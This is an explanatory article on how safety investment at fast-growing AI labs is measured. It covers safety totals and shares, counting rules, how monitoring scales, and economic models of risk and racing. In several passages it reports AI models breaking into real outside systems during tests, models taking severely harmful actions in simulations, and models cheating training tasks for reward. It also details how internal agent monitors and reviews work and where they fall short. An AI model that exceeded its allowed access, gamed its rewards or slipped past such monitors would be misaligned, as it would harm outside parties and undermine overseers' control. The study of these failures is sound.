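# Absolute and proportional safety investment at rapidly growing AI companies

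## Safety totals, safety shares and what counts as safety work

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Such labs put some of their staff, computing power and money into safety work, meaning work intended to keep AI systems from causing harm. The safety total is the absolute amount of any one of these resources that goes to safety work. The safety share is that total divided by a stated denominator, such as all the company's staff. The two rise and fall together at a company of steady size, but they can move in opposite directions at a company that grows several times over in a few years.

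A hypothetical lab has 500 staff, 50 of them on its safety team. Three years later it has 4,000 staff and a safety team of 200. Its safety total has quadrupled, but its safety share has fallen from 10% to 5%. A spokesman for the lab could truthfully report an increase while a critic truthfully reports a decrease.

The safety share falls whenever the whole grows faster than the safety part. The new share equals the old one multiplied by the growth of the part and divided by the growth of the whole, here 10% × 4 ÷ 8 = 5%. The company doubled each year while the safety team grew by about 59% a year, which is fast by most standards but too slow to hold the share. Of the 3,500 people the lab added, 150 went to safety, or about 4%, and any intake with less than 10% safety staff lowers a 10% share. The lab would have needed a safety team of 400 to keep its old share.

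A constant share of a growing total is a growing amount. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab whose compute (the computing power it uses to train, study or run AI models) doubles every six months. If the lab reserves a fixed 5% for safety, its safety compute doubles every six months too. It could also halve its safety share every six months without reducing its safety compute.

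A share can also fall with no change in safety work. If the hypothetical lab, back at 500 staff, hires 500 salespeople and nobody else, its 50 safety staff carry on as before, but the share drops from 10% to 5%. This is a composition effect, caused by growth in other departments. The share was also 5% in the first example, but the lab had four times as many safety staff.

### What goes above and below the line

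Three quantities can serve as the numerator of a safety share and at least six as its denominator.

| Quantity | Place in the fraction | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Numerator | Heads, or full-time equivalents: two people who each give half their time to safety make one full-time equivalent |
| Compute | Numerator | Chip time for safety experiments and, on some definitions, for checking customers' use |
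| Money | Numerator | Pay, chips and outside grants in one sum, which moves with salaries and chip prices |
| All staff | Denominator | Everyone on the payroll, including sales, support and recruiting |
| Research staff | Denominator | People who develop or study models, which depends on whom the lab calls a researcher |
| Research compute | Denominator | Compute for research and development, including training, but not for serving customers |
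| All compute | Denominator | Research compute plus customer service and, on some definitions, idle chips |
| Spending | Denominator | All the lab's costs, which can jump with one large chip contract |
| Revenue | Denominator | What customers pay, which can double with no change in what the staff do |

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Suppose 250 of the hypothetical lab's original 500 staff were researchers, including the safety team, and 800 of the later 4,000 are. Over those three years, the safety team grew from 20% to 25% of research staff but shrank from 10% to 5% of all staff. The share of research staff compares safety with the work that makes models stronger, while the share of all staff fell mostly because the lab hired people to sell and support its models. A 5% safety share therefore does not imply that the other 95% of staff are working to improve capabilities (what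 a model can do).

Compute is harder to classify than staff because the same chips can do many jobs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish a breakdown of their compute, with separate entries for serving customers, safeguard classifiers, research that advances capabilities, research that does not, and idle chips. Safeguard classifiers are automated systems that check a model's inputs or outputs for misuse. They run on customer traffic, so if a safety share counts them in the numerator but only research compute in the denominator, the numerator includes compute that the denominator leaves out.

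Some safety checks use very little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic has its model Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after responding. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. On one model, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separate classifier marked as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A lab that counted those conversations as customer service would report no safety compute for the check, and even perfect accounting would show very little.

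Safety's share of compute can be measured against all of a company's compute or only its research compute. The case for using all compute is that chips can be switched between uses. Gan cites Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If that is right, safety researchers could have had any chip that serves customers. But in the same filing, Anthropic warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to its needs. To the extent that it does, its compute is less fungible than the description suggests.

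Headcount has become harder to interpret because labs now hand much of their research to AI agents. With agents, 200 people may do far more than 200 people did without them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from this as other teams. They propose that companies track researcher headcount together with the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital, since none of their measures is reliable alone.

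### The kinds of work that may or may not count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, which tracks AI research by topic, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and had to write its own. Anyone who counts safety work inside a company meets the same difficulty, over a wider range of jobs:

- Alignment research tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend.
- Interpretability studies the internal workings of a model to explain its behaviour.
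- Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by building a weapon or breaking into a network.
- Misuse safeguards detect and block harmful requests from users.
- Security protects the model and the lab's systems from theft, intrusion and, more recently, from the lab's own AI agents.
- Trust and safety enforces the rules of use, handling abuse reports and closing accounts.
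- Policy covers the lab's dealings with governments and the writing of its own commitments.

Most people would count the first two as safety work. The later items are more disputed because security and trust and safety are ordinary functions of any large internet company, and a policy team may work on risk standards or lobby for cheaper electricity. At the hypothetical lab of 4,000, counting 120 security engineers and 80 trust-and-safety reviewers along with the safety team of 200 would double the safety share to its original 10%.

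Published definitions differ in what they count as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses language models to sort research papers and treats its definitions as its main design decision. It limits AI safety to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and puts discrimination and privacy loss under AI ethics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes an area on societal resilience, which covers hardening society against AI and responding to incidents. Research on how hospitals should respond to a failed AI system would clearly count as safety work under the Singapore Consensus, but not obviously under *Whose Safety?*.

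Labs can use the same name for a category of safety work but count different work under it. For dangerous-capability testing, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends explicitly measuring harmful uplift, which is the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what search engines, open documents and ordinary software already provide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track something similar, but their tasks, criteria and reporting differ too much for anyone to compare the results.

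Staff also move between safety and other work without changing their titles. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from model training into safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. A count of the safety team's members would miss all of these people, while a count of everyone assigned to such work on a single day in May might record them all as permanent safety staff. Full-time equivalents are more accurate because they account for how long people spend on the work. If all 150 engineers had stayed three months, they would have contributed about 38 person-years, though some of that went to reliability, which is only partly a safety matter.

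### Mixed-purpose work

Some work improves both a model's safety and its capabilities. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a request by rambling or by continuing the user's text. Further training teaches it to do what the user asked, which makes it easier to control and also makes it a product people will pay for. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists instruction-following on safe inputs as the first of four steps toward controlling the motivations of an advanced AI.

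When the same work serves both safety and capabilities, nothing in the work shows which one it should count towards. Asking the engineers what they intended does not settle it, since many will say both, and the chips' computing time cannot be divided between the two either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes a stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. An accountant could assign that stage to safety, to capabilities, or half to each, but would have no measurement to justify the choice.

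Repairs to training are also hard to classify as safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, some of which let a model earn rewards by cheating. The company has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, so fixing them looks like safety work. But a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks is also a worse coder, so a lab with no interest in safety would want many of the same repairs. The tasks' usual owners were among the people who made the repairs.

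One response is to count only work separable from general progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) defines safety research that way, after finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and training compute. This rule stops a lab from presenting every better model as a safety achievement, but it can also exclude work that reduces harm merely because the work is useful in other ways. For example, better methods for checking a model's answers make training less likely to reward the wrong behaviour, and they also make the model more valuable to customers.

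Proposals to slow AI development define safety work strictly. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work slip through. This strictness makes sense for a limit that companies will try to get around, but it gives only a lower bound when used to measure safety effort. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for their purpose but would leave much of a policy team's work out of such a measure.

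How mixed-purpose work is counted can change the direction of a trend as well as its level. Suppose the hypothetical lab had 10 people on instruction-following at the start and 300 at the end, none of them on the safety team. The safety share falls from 10% to 5% if they are excluded but rises from 12% to 12.5% if they are all counted.

### Yearly effort and accumulated results

A safety total for one year is a flow of effort during that year. The results of earlier effort are a stock of working techniques, tools, and knowledge of how models fail. The flow and the stock can diverge as sharply as totals and shares do. The example below returns to the hypothetical lab and assumes steady yearly growth rates, with each headcount held for a full year.

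| Year | All staff | Safety staff | Safety share | Accumulated safety person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% | 129 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 126 | 6.3% | 255 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 455 |

The accumulated effort grows ninefold while the share halves. If the lab dissolved its safety team in year 5, the flow of new work would drop to zero, but the 455 person-years already done would remain and could keep protecting people. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the chance of catastrophe in every later month, so knowledge gained earlier reduces risk over more months.

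Person-years are only a rough measure of that knowledge. A lab can gain knowledge with little work of its own by adopting a technique another lab has published. Results also become outdated. Anthropic has had to develop its tools for detecting unwanted behavior in training with each generation of models, so part of each year's work goes to keeping up. Some safety work, such as reviewing flagged conversations, adds little lasting knowledge and has to be repeated as new cases arrive each day.

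### Why outsiders have to estimate

Labs know, or could find out, how many of their people work on safety and how many chips they use for it. Outsiders mostly cannot, so they estimate these numbers from staff profiles, job titles, published papers and occasional company statements, and their published estimates disagree. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls her own estimate rough in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

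Some labs have begun to disclose more about their internal work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs and offers a snapshot of its own figures, including compute allocation. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute one of "the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The quantity of compute is easier to verify than its purpose, since an outsider who can count chips still cannot easily tell a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment.

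Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect compute and spending figures in confidence, perhaps releasing only industry totals. They also suggest that independent researchers meanwhile estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. Dean and Larsen want audited disclosures, possibly every two weeks. Because a lab could mislabel its projects, they also want it to publish descriptions of a random sample of the work it labels non-capabilities, perhaps 30 projects at a time, so that readers could judge the labels.

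## Which safety tasks must grow with the company

How many safety staff a lab needs depends on the task, and even full disclosure of its current staff would not settle that number. If a lab works out how to stop its models from cheating in training, it can use the method on later models no matter how many customers it has. Reading abuse reports by hand, however, takes about twice as many people when the number of reports doubles. For each kind of safety work, the table lists what creates the need, a denominator that tracks the need, and one that does not.

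| Task | What makes more of it necessary | A denominator that fits | One that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Unsolved problems, including new ones that stronger models bring | Open problems, though nobody can count them exactly | All staff |
| Dangerous-capability testing | More models, stronger models, more kinds of harm | Models multiplied by kinds of harm | Customers |
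| Checking code and training tasks | More code and more tasks | Code and tasks produced | Research staff |
| Misuse safeguards | More conversations, more routes to the model | Conversations | Research compute |
| Oversight of the lab's own agents | More agent actions | Agent actions | Employees |
| Security | More sites, more people with access, more valuable models | Sites and accounts with access | Revenue |
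| Trust and safety | More accounts and more abuse | Abuse reports | Research staff |
| Policy | More governments to deal with, more commitments to keep | Jurisdictions | All compute |

### Research, testing and checking

The amount of safety research needed depends least on the size of the company. For example, Zhang and colleagues had to devise Claude's self-assessment of its conversations only once. It can cover new customers without new researchers, and it improves as the models do. In its first months, it found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Each check takes a little compute, so the total compute doubles when the number of conversations doubles.

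New problems require more research. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner had built the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. The company concluded that biased reasoning played a part, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe. A lab with 500 staff would have had as much to learn from those incidents as one with 5,000.

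The amount of testing depends on how many models a lab has and how many kinds of harm it tests them for, not on how many customers they have. A lab that tests two new models a year for three kinds of harm has six assessments to run. With six models and five kinds of harm, it has 30.

Stronger models also make each assessment harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Anthropic has the same trouble, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name. Anthropic's models score too high on its best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to separate a strong model from a stronger one. Someone then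 has to write harder tests. Each test run also takes more work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic's outside partners must now verify that a test environment is isolated before each evaluation and watch the model throughout.

The work of checking code can grow faster than the engineering staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to code) among the company's safeguards. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of human reviewers had grown only in proportion to the number of engineers, they would have an eighth as much time for each line. AI reviewers can do much of the reading, but some checks still need a person. In summer 2026 Anthropic paused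 its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still paused, awaiting manual review.

### Misuse safeguards and security

Safeguards against misuse have to cover every conversation and every route by which people reach a model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that there were roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later reviewed the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The contractors worked through outside vendors, so a count of Anthropic's staff would leave them out. Tracking the share of conversations that the classifiers covered would have exposed the gap, while tracking the size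 of the safety team, in absolute terms or as a share of staff, would not.

Security depends on what a lab has to protect and who can reach it. The most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since a thief who copies them has the model. The commentary on Anthropic's *August 2026 Risk Report* summarizes why the company expects the weights to become harder to protect. Each new computing site gives attackers another target, and some of the companies that run the sites have less mature security than others. Attackers with better models may improve faster than defences do. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the lab closes off easier ways to copy a model's abilities.

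One of Anthropic's controls requires two people to approve access to the model weights, which takes more staff time as more people need access. Revenue is a poor guide to how much security work a lab needs, because a price rise increases revenue without adding sites to defend, and a lab may open several sites long before they earn anything.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of figures the company published in September. A live monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block or alter it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news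 report on the same figures, puts the number of agent decisions that month at more than a billion. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 over the month and nearly 700 a day.

A separate offline system reviews the agents' finished work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a further check, and human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. These figures cover only the offline review, so they do not show how many of the actions blocked by the live monitor anyone looked at.

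Suppose the number of agents doubles and they behave as before. The live monitor must then check two billion decisions a month, which takes about twice the compute and few, if any, extra staff. The offline system flags 200,000 transcripts a week. If people still read 50, they see one in 4,000. A small team could keep up the old rate by reading 100. But reading all of the original 100,000 flagged transcripts would occupy about 420 people full-time, even at ten minutes each. Ten minutes is little time to review an agent's work, since the test runs in the four break-in incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

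The number of cases that reach people may therefore depend on how many they have time to read. The commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, which covers February to July, also gives about 50 cases a week. Anthropic was extending its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents that summer, so one might have expected the number to rise. Two similar figures are weak evidence, though, and the wider monitoring may have found few urgent cases.

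Anthropic's search for further break-ins shows how much transcript reading can be automated. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR's independent investigation of those four will take at least eight weeks. With filters like these, a lab can go through a hundred times as many transcripts while the number of serious cases, and so the human workload, stays about the same. The drawback is that people see only what the filters flag.

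The number of employees is a poor guide to how much monitoring a company needs, because each employee can direct many agents and, as Wheatley notes, each agent can hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents. The number of chips is also a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A monitoring budget tied to the number of chips would have fallen behind the agents' work by a factor of almost 1.8.

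If a monitor's accuracy stays the same, it lets more harm through as the number of agents grows, even if monitoring grows in step with them. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous actions misses 10 out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000. To keep the number of misses constant, the lab has to improve the monitor or make the agents behave better, and both are research problems. The block rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. One block in 47,000 could mean that the agents are well behaved or that the monitor is lenient. According to Park, an outsider would need the monitor's detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent third-party testing to tell which is true.

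### The argument for totals

The argument for tracking total safety investment is that knowledge can be reused. If 200 researchers find a way to detect deception in a model, the finding is as useful to a company of 40,000 people as to one of 4,000, and other labs can use it too. Gan's model builds in this assumption by treating knowledge as a lasting stock. On this view, a drop in safety staff from 10% to 5% of the company is not a concern if it only reflects the hiring of other staff, such as salespeople. The lab with four times as many safety researchers will probably learn more, and what it learns protects everyone who uses the model.

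But findings about one model may not apply to the next. Anthropic examined three of the break-in incidents in depth and the fourth only briefly, partly because the fourth involved an early version of an older model, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. The company also says monitoring models and stopping them from cheating in training get harder as models advance.

Some lessons seem to carry over to newer models. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs. Anthropic found that adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduces biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. However, it is unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour.

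A safety total is therefore most informative when the knowledge behind it lasts. Suppose that half of what the hypothetical lab has learned goes out of date each year. Of the 455 person-years of work accumulated by the fourth year, only 289 would still be current. That is almost six times the first year's amount, but the lab would need about 145 person-years of new work in the fifth year to maintain it. If stronger models made old findings go out of date faster, even research would require more effort as capability rose to keep the same amount of current knowledge.

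### The argument for shares

Olson criticizes the total size of the field by remarking that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson's sharper criticism concerns safety's share of investment, which looks like "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into making the systems more powerful. Nearly every department gets bigger in a company that is growing several times over, so a bigger safety team is weak evidence of the company's priorities. Safety's share shows how the company chose to use money and people that it could have used elsewhere. Some proposals would require a minimum share.

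Safety's share of investment may also indicate whether it is keeping up with capabilities. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In its assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic calls it critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance. In an earlier statement quoted by The Decoder, the company wanted the world to have the option of a pause, partly to let alignment research keep up. If safety does need to keep pace with capabilities, a lab that doubles its safety work while quadrupling its capabilities work may be falling behind.

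The best objection is that safety's share can rise because the company cut other work. If the hypothetical lab of 4,000 dismissed 2,000 people from sales and support, its 200 safety staff would go from 5% to 10% of all staff but be no better able to make its models safe. However, the effect depends on which work is cut. If the lab instead kept its salespeople and halved the 600 researchers who are not on the safety team, safety staff would rise from 25% to 40% of research staff, though only from 5% to 5.4% of all staff. The safety team would still be no larger, but it would probably have longer to study each model before the next one arrived.

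So the objection is strong against setting safety investment as a share of all staff, but much weaker against setting it as a share of research staff. When Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks, it cut capabilities work and gained time to build a classifier to monitor those tasks.

Even a share of research measures effort, not progress. Anthropic cautions, according to IT之家, that its figure of 6% of AI research compute does not capture its whole safety effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Chan and colleagues propose measuring outcomes, including whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace. These are harder to measure than a share, but closer to what people who cite shares want to know.

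### Whether the effort is enough

A lab could double both its safety team and the share of its resources spent on safety in a year and still release a model that it cannot control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, holds that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. Neither the total safety investment nor its share can show whether a company is doing enough, because neither measures the size of the danger. Formal models represent that danger as a hazard that changes with both capability and safety knowledge.

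Two proposals tie a lab's conduct directly to the danger. Kaplan describes one by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which labs would set common limits on their models, based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. As Kaplan describes it, the proposal does not depend on how many safety staff a lab needs to reach that milestone.

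The other comes from IFP, a US think tank, which would set thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources out of that research and into making it safer or spreading existing AI more widely. Spreading existing AI could reduce the danger without changing safety's share of all compute.

But somebody has to judge what is enough, and even well-informed people disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access to private data. They agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

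Readers outside the company see much less of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. A lab that wants to move ahead can always choose the reassuring interpretation of such evidence, but a headcount is harder to reinterpret.

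For some tasks, though, it is fairly easy to define how much work is enough. The September figures include coverage, the proportion of agent actions that pass through a monitor, which was 100% in August. Anthropic also proposes tracking how long reviews take. Training tasks left paused until someone can examine them are a direct sign of too few reviewers. The staff and compute needed to meet these targets may increase as the company grows, even though the targets stay the same.

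Alignment research has no such target, because nobody knows how much of it remains to be done. Mowshowitz's verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the problems are. If they are hard but the company's approaches could solve them, running its operations better could be enough, and that seems achievable. If they are much harder than that, Mowshowitz thinks things look grim for everyone, and more people doing the same kind of safety work might not help much.

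## Formal models of safety effort and growth

Nobody can count the alignment problems that remain, but economists have worked out when a fixed safety share would keep risk from rising. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models an economy whose growth brings both prosperity and the danger of a civilisation-ending catastrophe. The danger takes the form of a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet:

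δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ is the hazard rate, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its general level. C is the economy's total consumption, which rises with its output. H is its total production of safety goods, from pollution controls to laboratory protection. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. With ε at 1.2, 1% more consumption means about 1.2% more hazard. The model uses totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on the number of weapons, not the number per person.

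Now let everything grow by a factor g while safety keeps its share. Both C and H become g times as large:

δ̄ × (gC)^ε × (gH)^(−β) = g^(ε − β) × δ

The hazard therefore changes by a factor of g^(ε − β). With a constant safety share, it rises if consumption has the stronger effect (ε > β) and falls if safety does (β > ε). To keep the hazard level, safety has to grow by a factor of g^(ε/β).

The table shows the results for fourfold growth, using exponents chosen only for illustration. The last column applies the formula to the hypothetical lab from earlier, whose staff grew eightfold while its safety team grew fourfold.

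| ε | β | Hazard after everything grows fourfold | Safety growth that would hold it level | Hazard at the hypothetical lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.74 times as high | 8-fold | 4 times as high |
| 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 4-fold | 2 times as high |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.57 times as high | 2.5-fold | Unchanged |

Aschenbrenner does not claim that the formula applies to a single company, so this use of it is only an illustration. Total staff is also a crude proxy for whatever makes a lab dangerous. Still, the hazard in the last column ranges from unchanged to quadrupled depending on the exponents, so the two usual statistics are not enough to determine how it changed. The result also depends on the choice of denominator. If the danger comes from the lab's other researchers, who only tripled in number, the hazard rises by 23% with the exponents in the top row and falls by more than half with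 those in the bottom row.

According to Aschenbrenner, earlier work on catastrophes implicitly assumed that spending a constant share on safety keeps risk constant. That is true only if ε and β are exactly equal. Even then, a catastrophe is eventually certain because the risk never falls.

### When the share has to rise

If ε is larger than β, a society can still survive by raising its safety share as it grows. Aschenbrenner finds that people would want to do this. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and scientists into safety. In a simulation with ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the share of workers in safety is about 5% today and climbs towards 100% over the following centuries. The hazard rises for a while before it falls.

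Raising the share of people who work on safety can only do so much. Once nearly everyone does, further progress depends on population growth and on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The hazard keeps growing whatever anyone does if ε exceeds β by too much, meaning that (ε − β)/β is larger than a measure of the returns to research. Aschenbrenner puts this measure between 0.5 and 2. The exponents in the top row of the table give exactly 0.5, so under the most pessimistic value in that range, a society with those exponents could at best stop its hazard from growing.

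Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model with new notation in a paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*. The hazard is now δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep. The safety share, 1 − x, is the fraction they give up. It is broader than a budget share because it includes consumption lost to bans on risky technology as well as direct spending.

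In this version, a constant safety share always lets the hazard rise as technology advances, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive. They do so to grant the pessimist's premise that technology has made the world more dangerous and will continue to unless policy changes. Their simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology improves fourfold and the safety share stays the same, the hazard quadruples. Keeping the hazard constant requires halving x, so a society that had been giving up 10% of its possible consumption would have to give up 55%. It would still consume twice as much as before.

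Their main result is that a civilisation that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

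Whether faster growth reduces the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. If having a technology is dangerous, faster growth helps by shortening the time before society moves past it. If the danger comes from developing each new technology, and each carries a separate risk, developing them sooner doesn't change the total. The optimistic result also requires someone to sacrifice more for safety as the danger grows. In the model, a planner acting for the whole society does this, and a company with rivals is in a very different position.

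### A lab that divides its compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The stock of safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so equal additions to S cut the hazard by the same proportion. At full speed, half of the hazard comes from operating the current model and half from moving to a stronger one.

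In this model, capability research depends on the amount of compute it gets, while safety research depends on its share of the total. A lab that keeps 5% of its compute for safety learns at the same monthly rate even after its total compute grows eightfold. In effect, each further halving of the hazard takes more compute than the last. Anyone who thinks that safety totals matter more than shares would have reason to dispute this equation first. If learning depended on the amount of safety compute instead, the model would give more favorable results for a lab whose safety share was falling.

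Raising the share of compute spent on safety also has a limited effect. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Moving from 5% of compute to all of it, a 20-fold increase, therefore multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.74. Halving the hazard takes about eight months at the usual 5% and still takes 2.9 months when the lab spends all its compute on safety.

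Gan runs the model on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outclassing top human experts in 18 months. With a constant 5% safety share, the hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, while the lab's safety compute grows eightfold. These results follow from the group's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is far above what most surveys of AI researchers find. Gan does not present the results as estimates.

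### Safety as speed given up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams will be when they are racing each other to build the first powerful AI. The model does not include growth. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Unlike a single planner, the teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

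Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The chance of disaster also rises by the size of the reduction in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e × n).

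With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Surprisingly, if two teams with enmity at 1 know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The model assumes that safety trades off against speed at a fixed rate. Teams in it can't do research that lets later precautions slow them down less, use a rival's findings, or do work that serves both safety and capability, such as instruction-following training. The more of such work there is, the less the model applies. It fits best where safety requires waiting, as when a lab holds back a finished AI model for another month of testing.

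The safety level s is the chance that the AI turns out well. Because s is neither a total nor a share, the model has no direct bearing on which of the two to track.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer racing model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it can raise or lower the risk of doom. The direction of that effect changes at a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. In this model, a lab that gets richer may therefore become safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market, and one could not tell which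 from its staff list.

### How much a society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks what it would be worth paying to make that less dangerous. An average person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, a one-time risk of extinction either strikes or passes. Its size is

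δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

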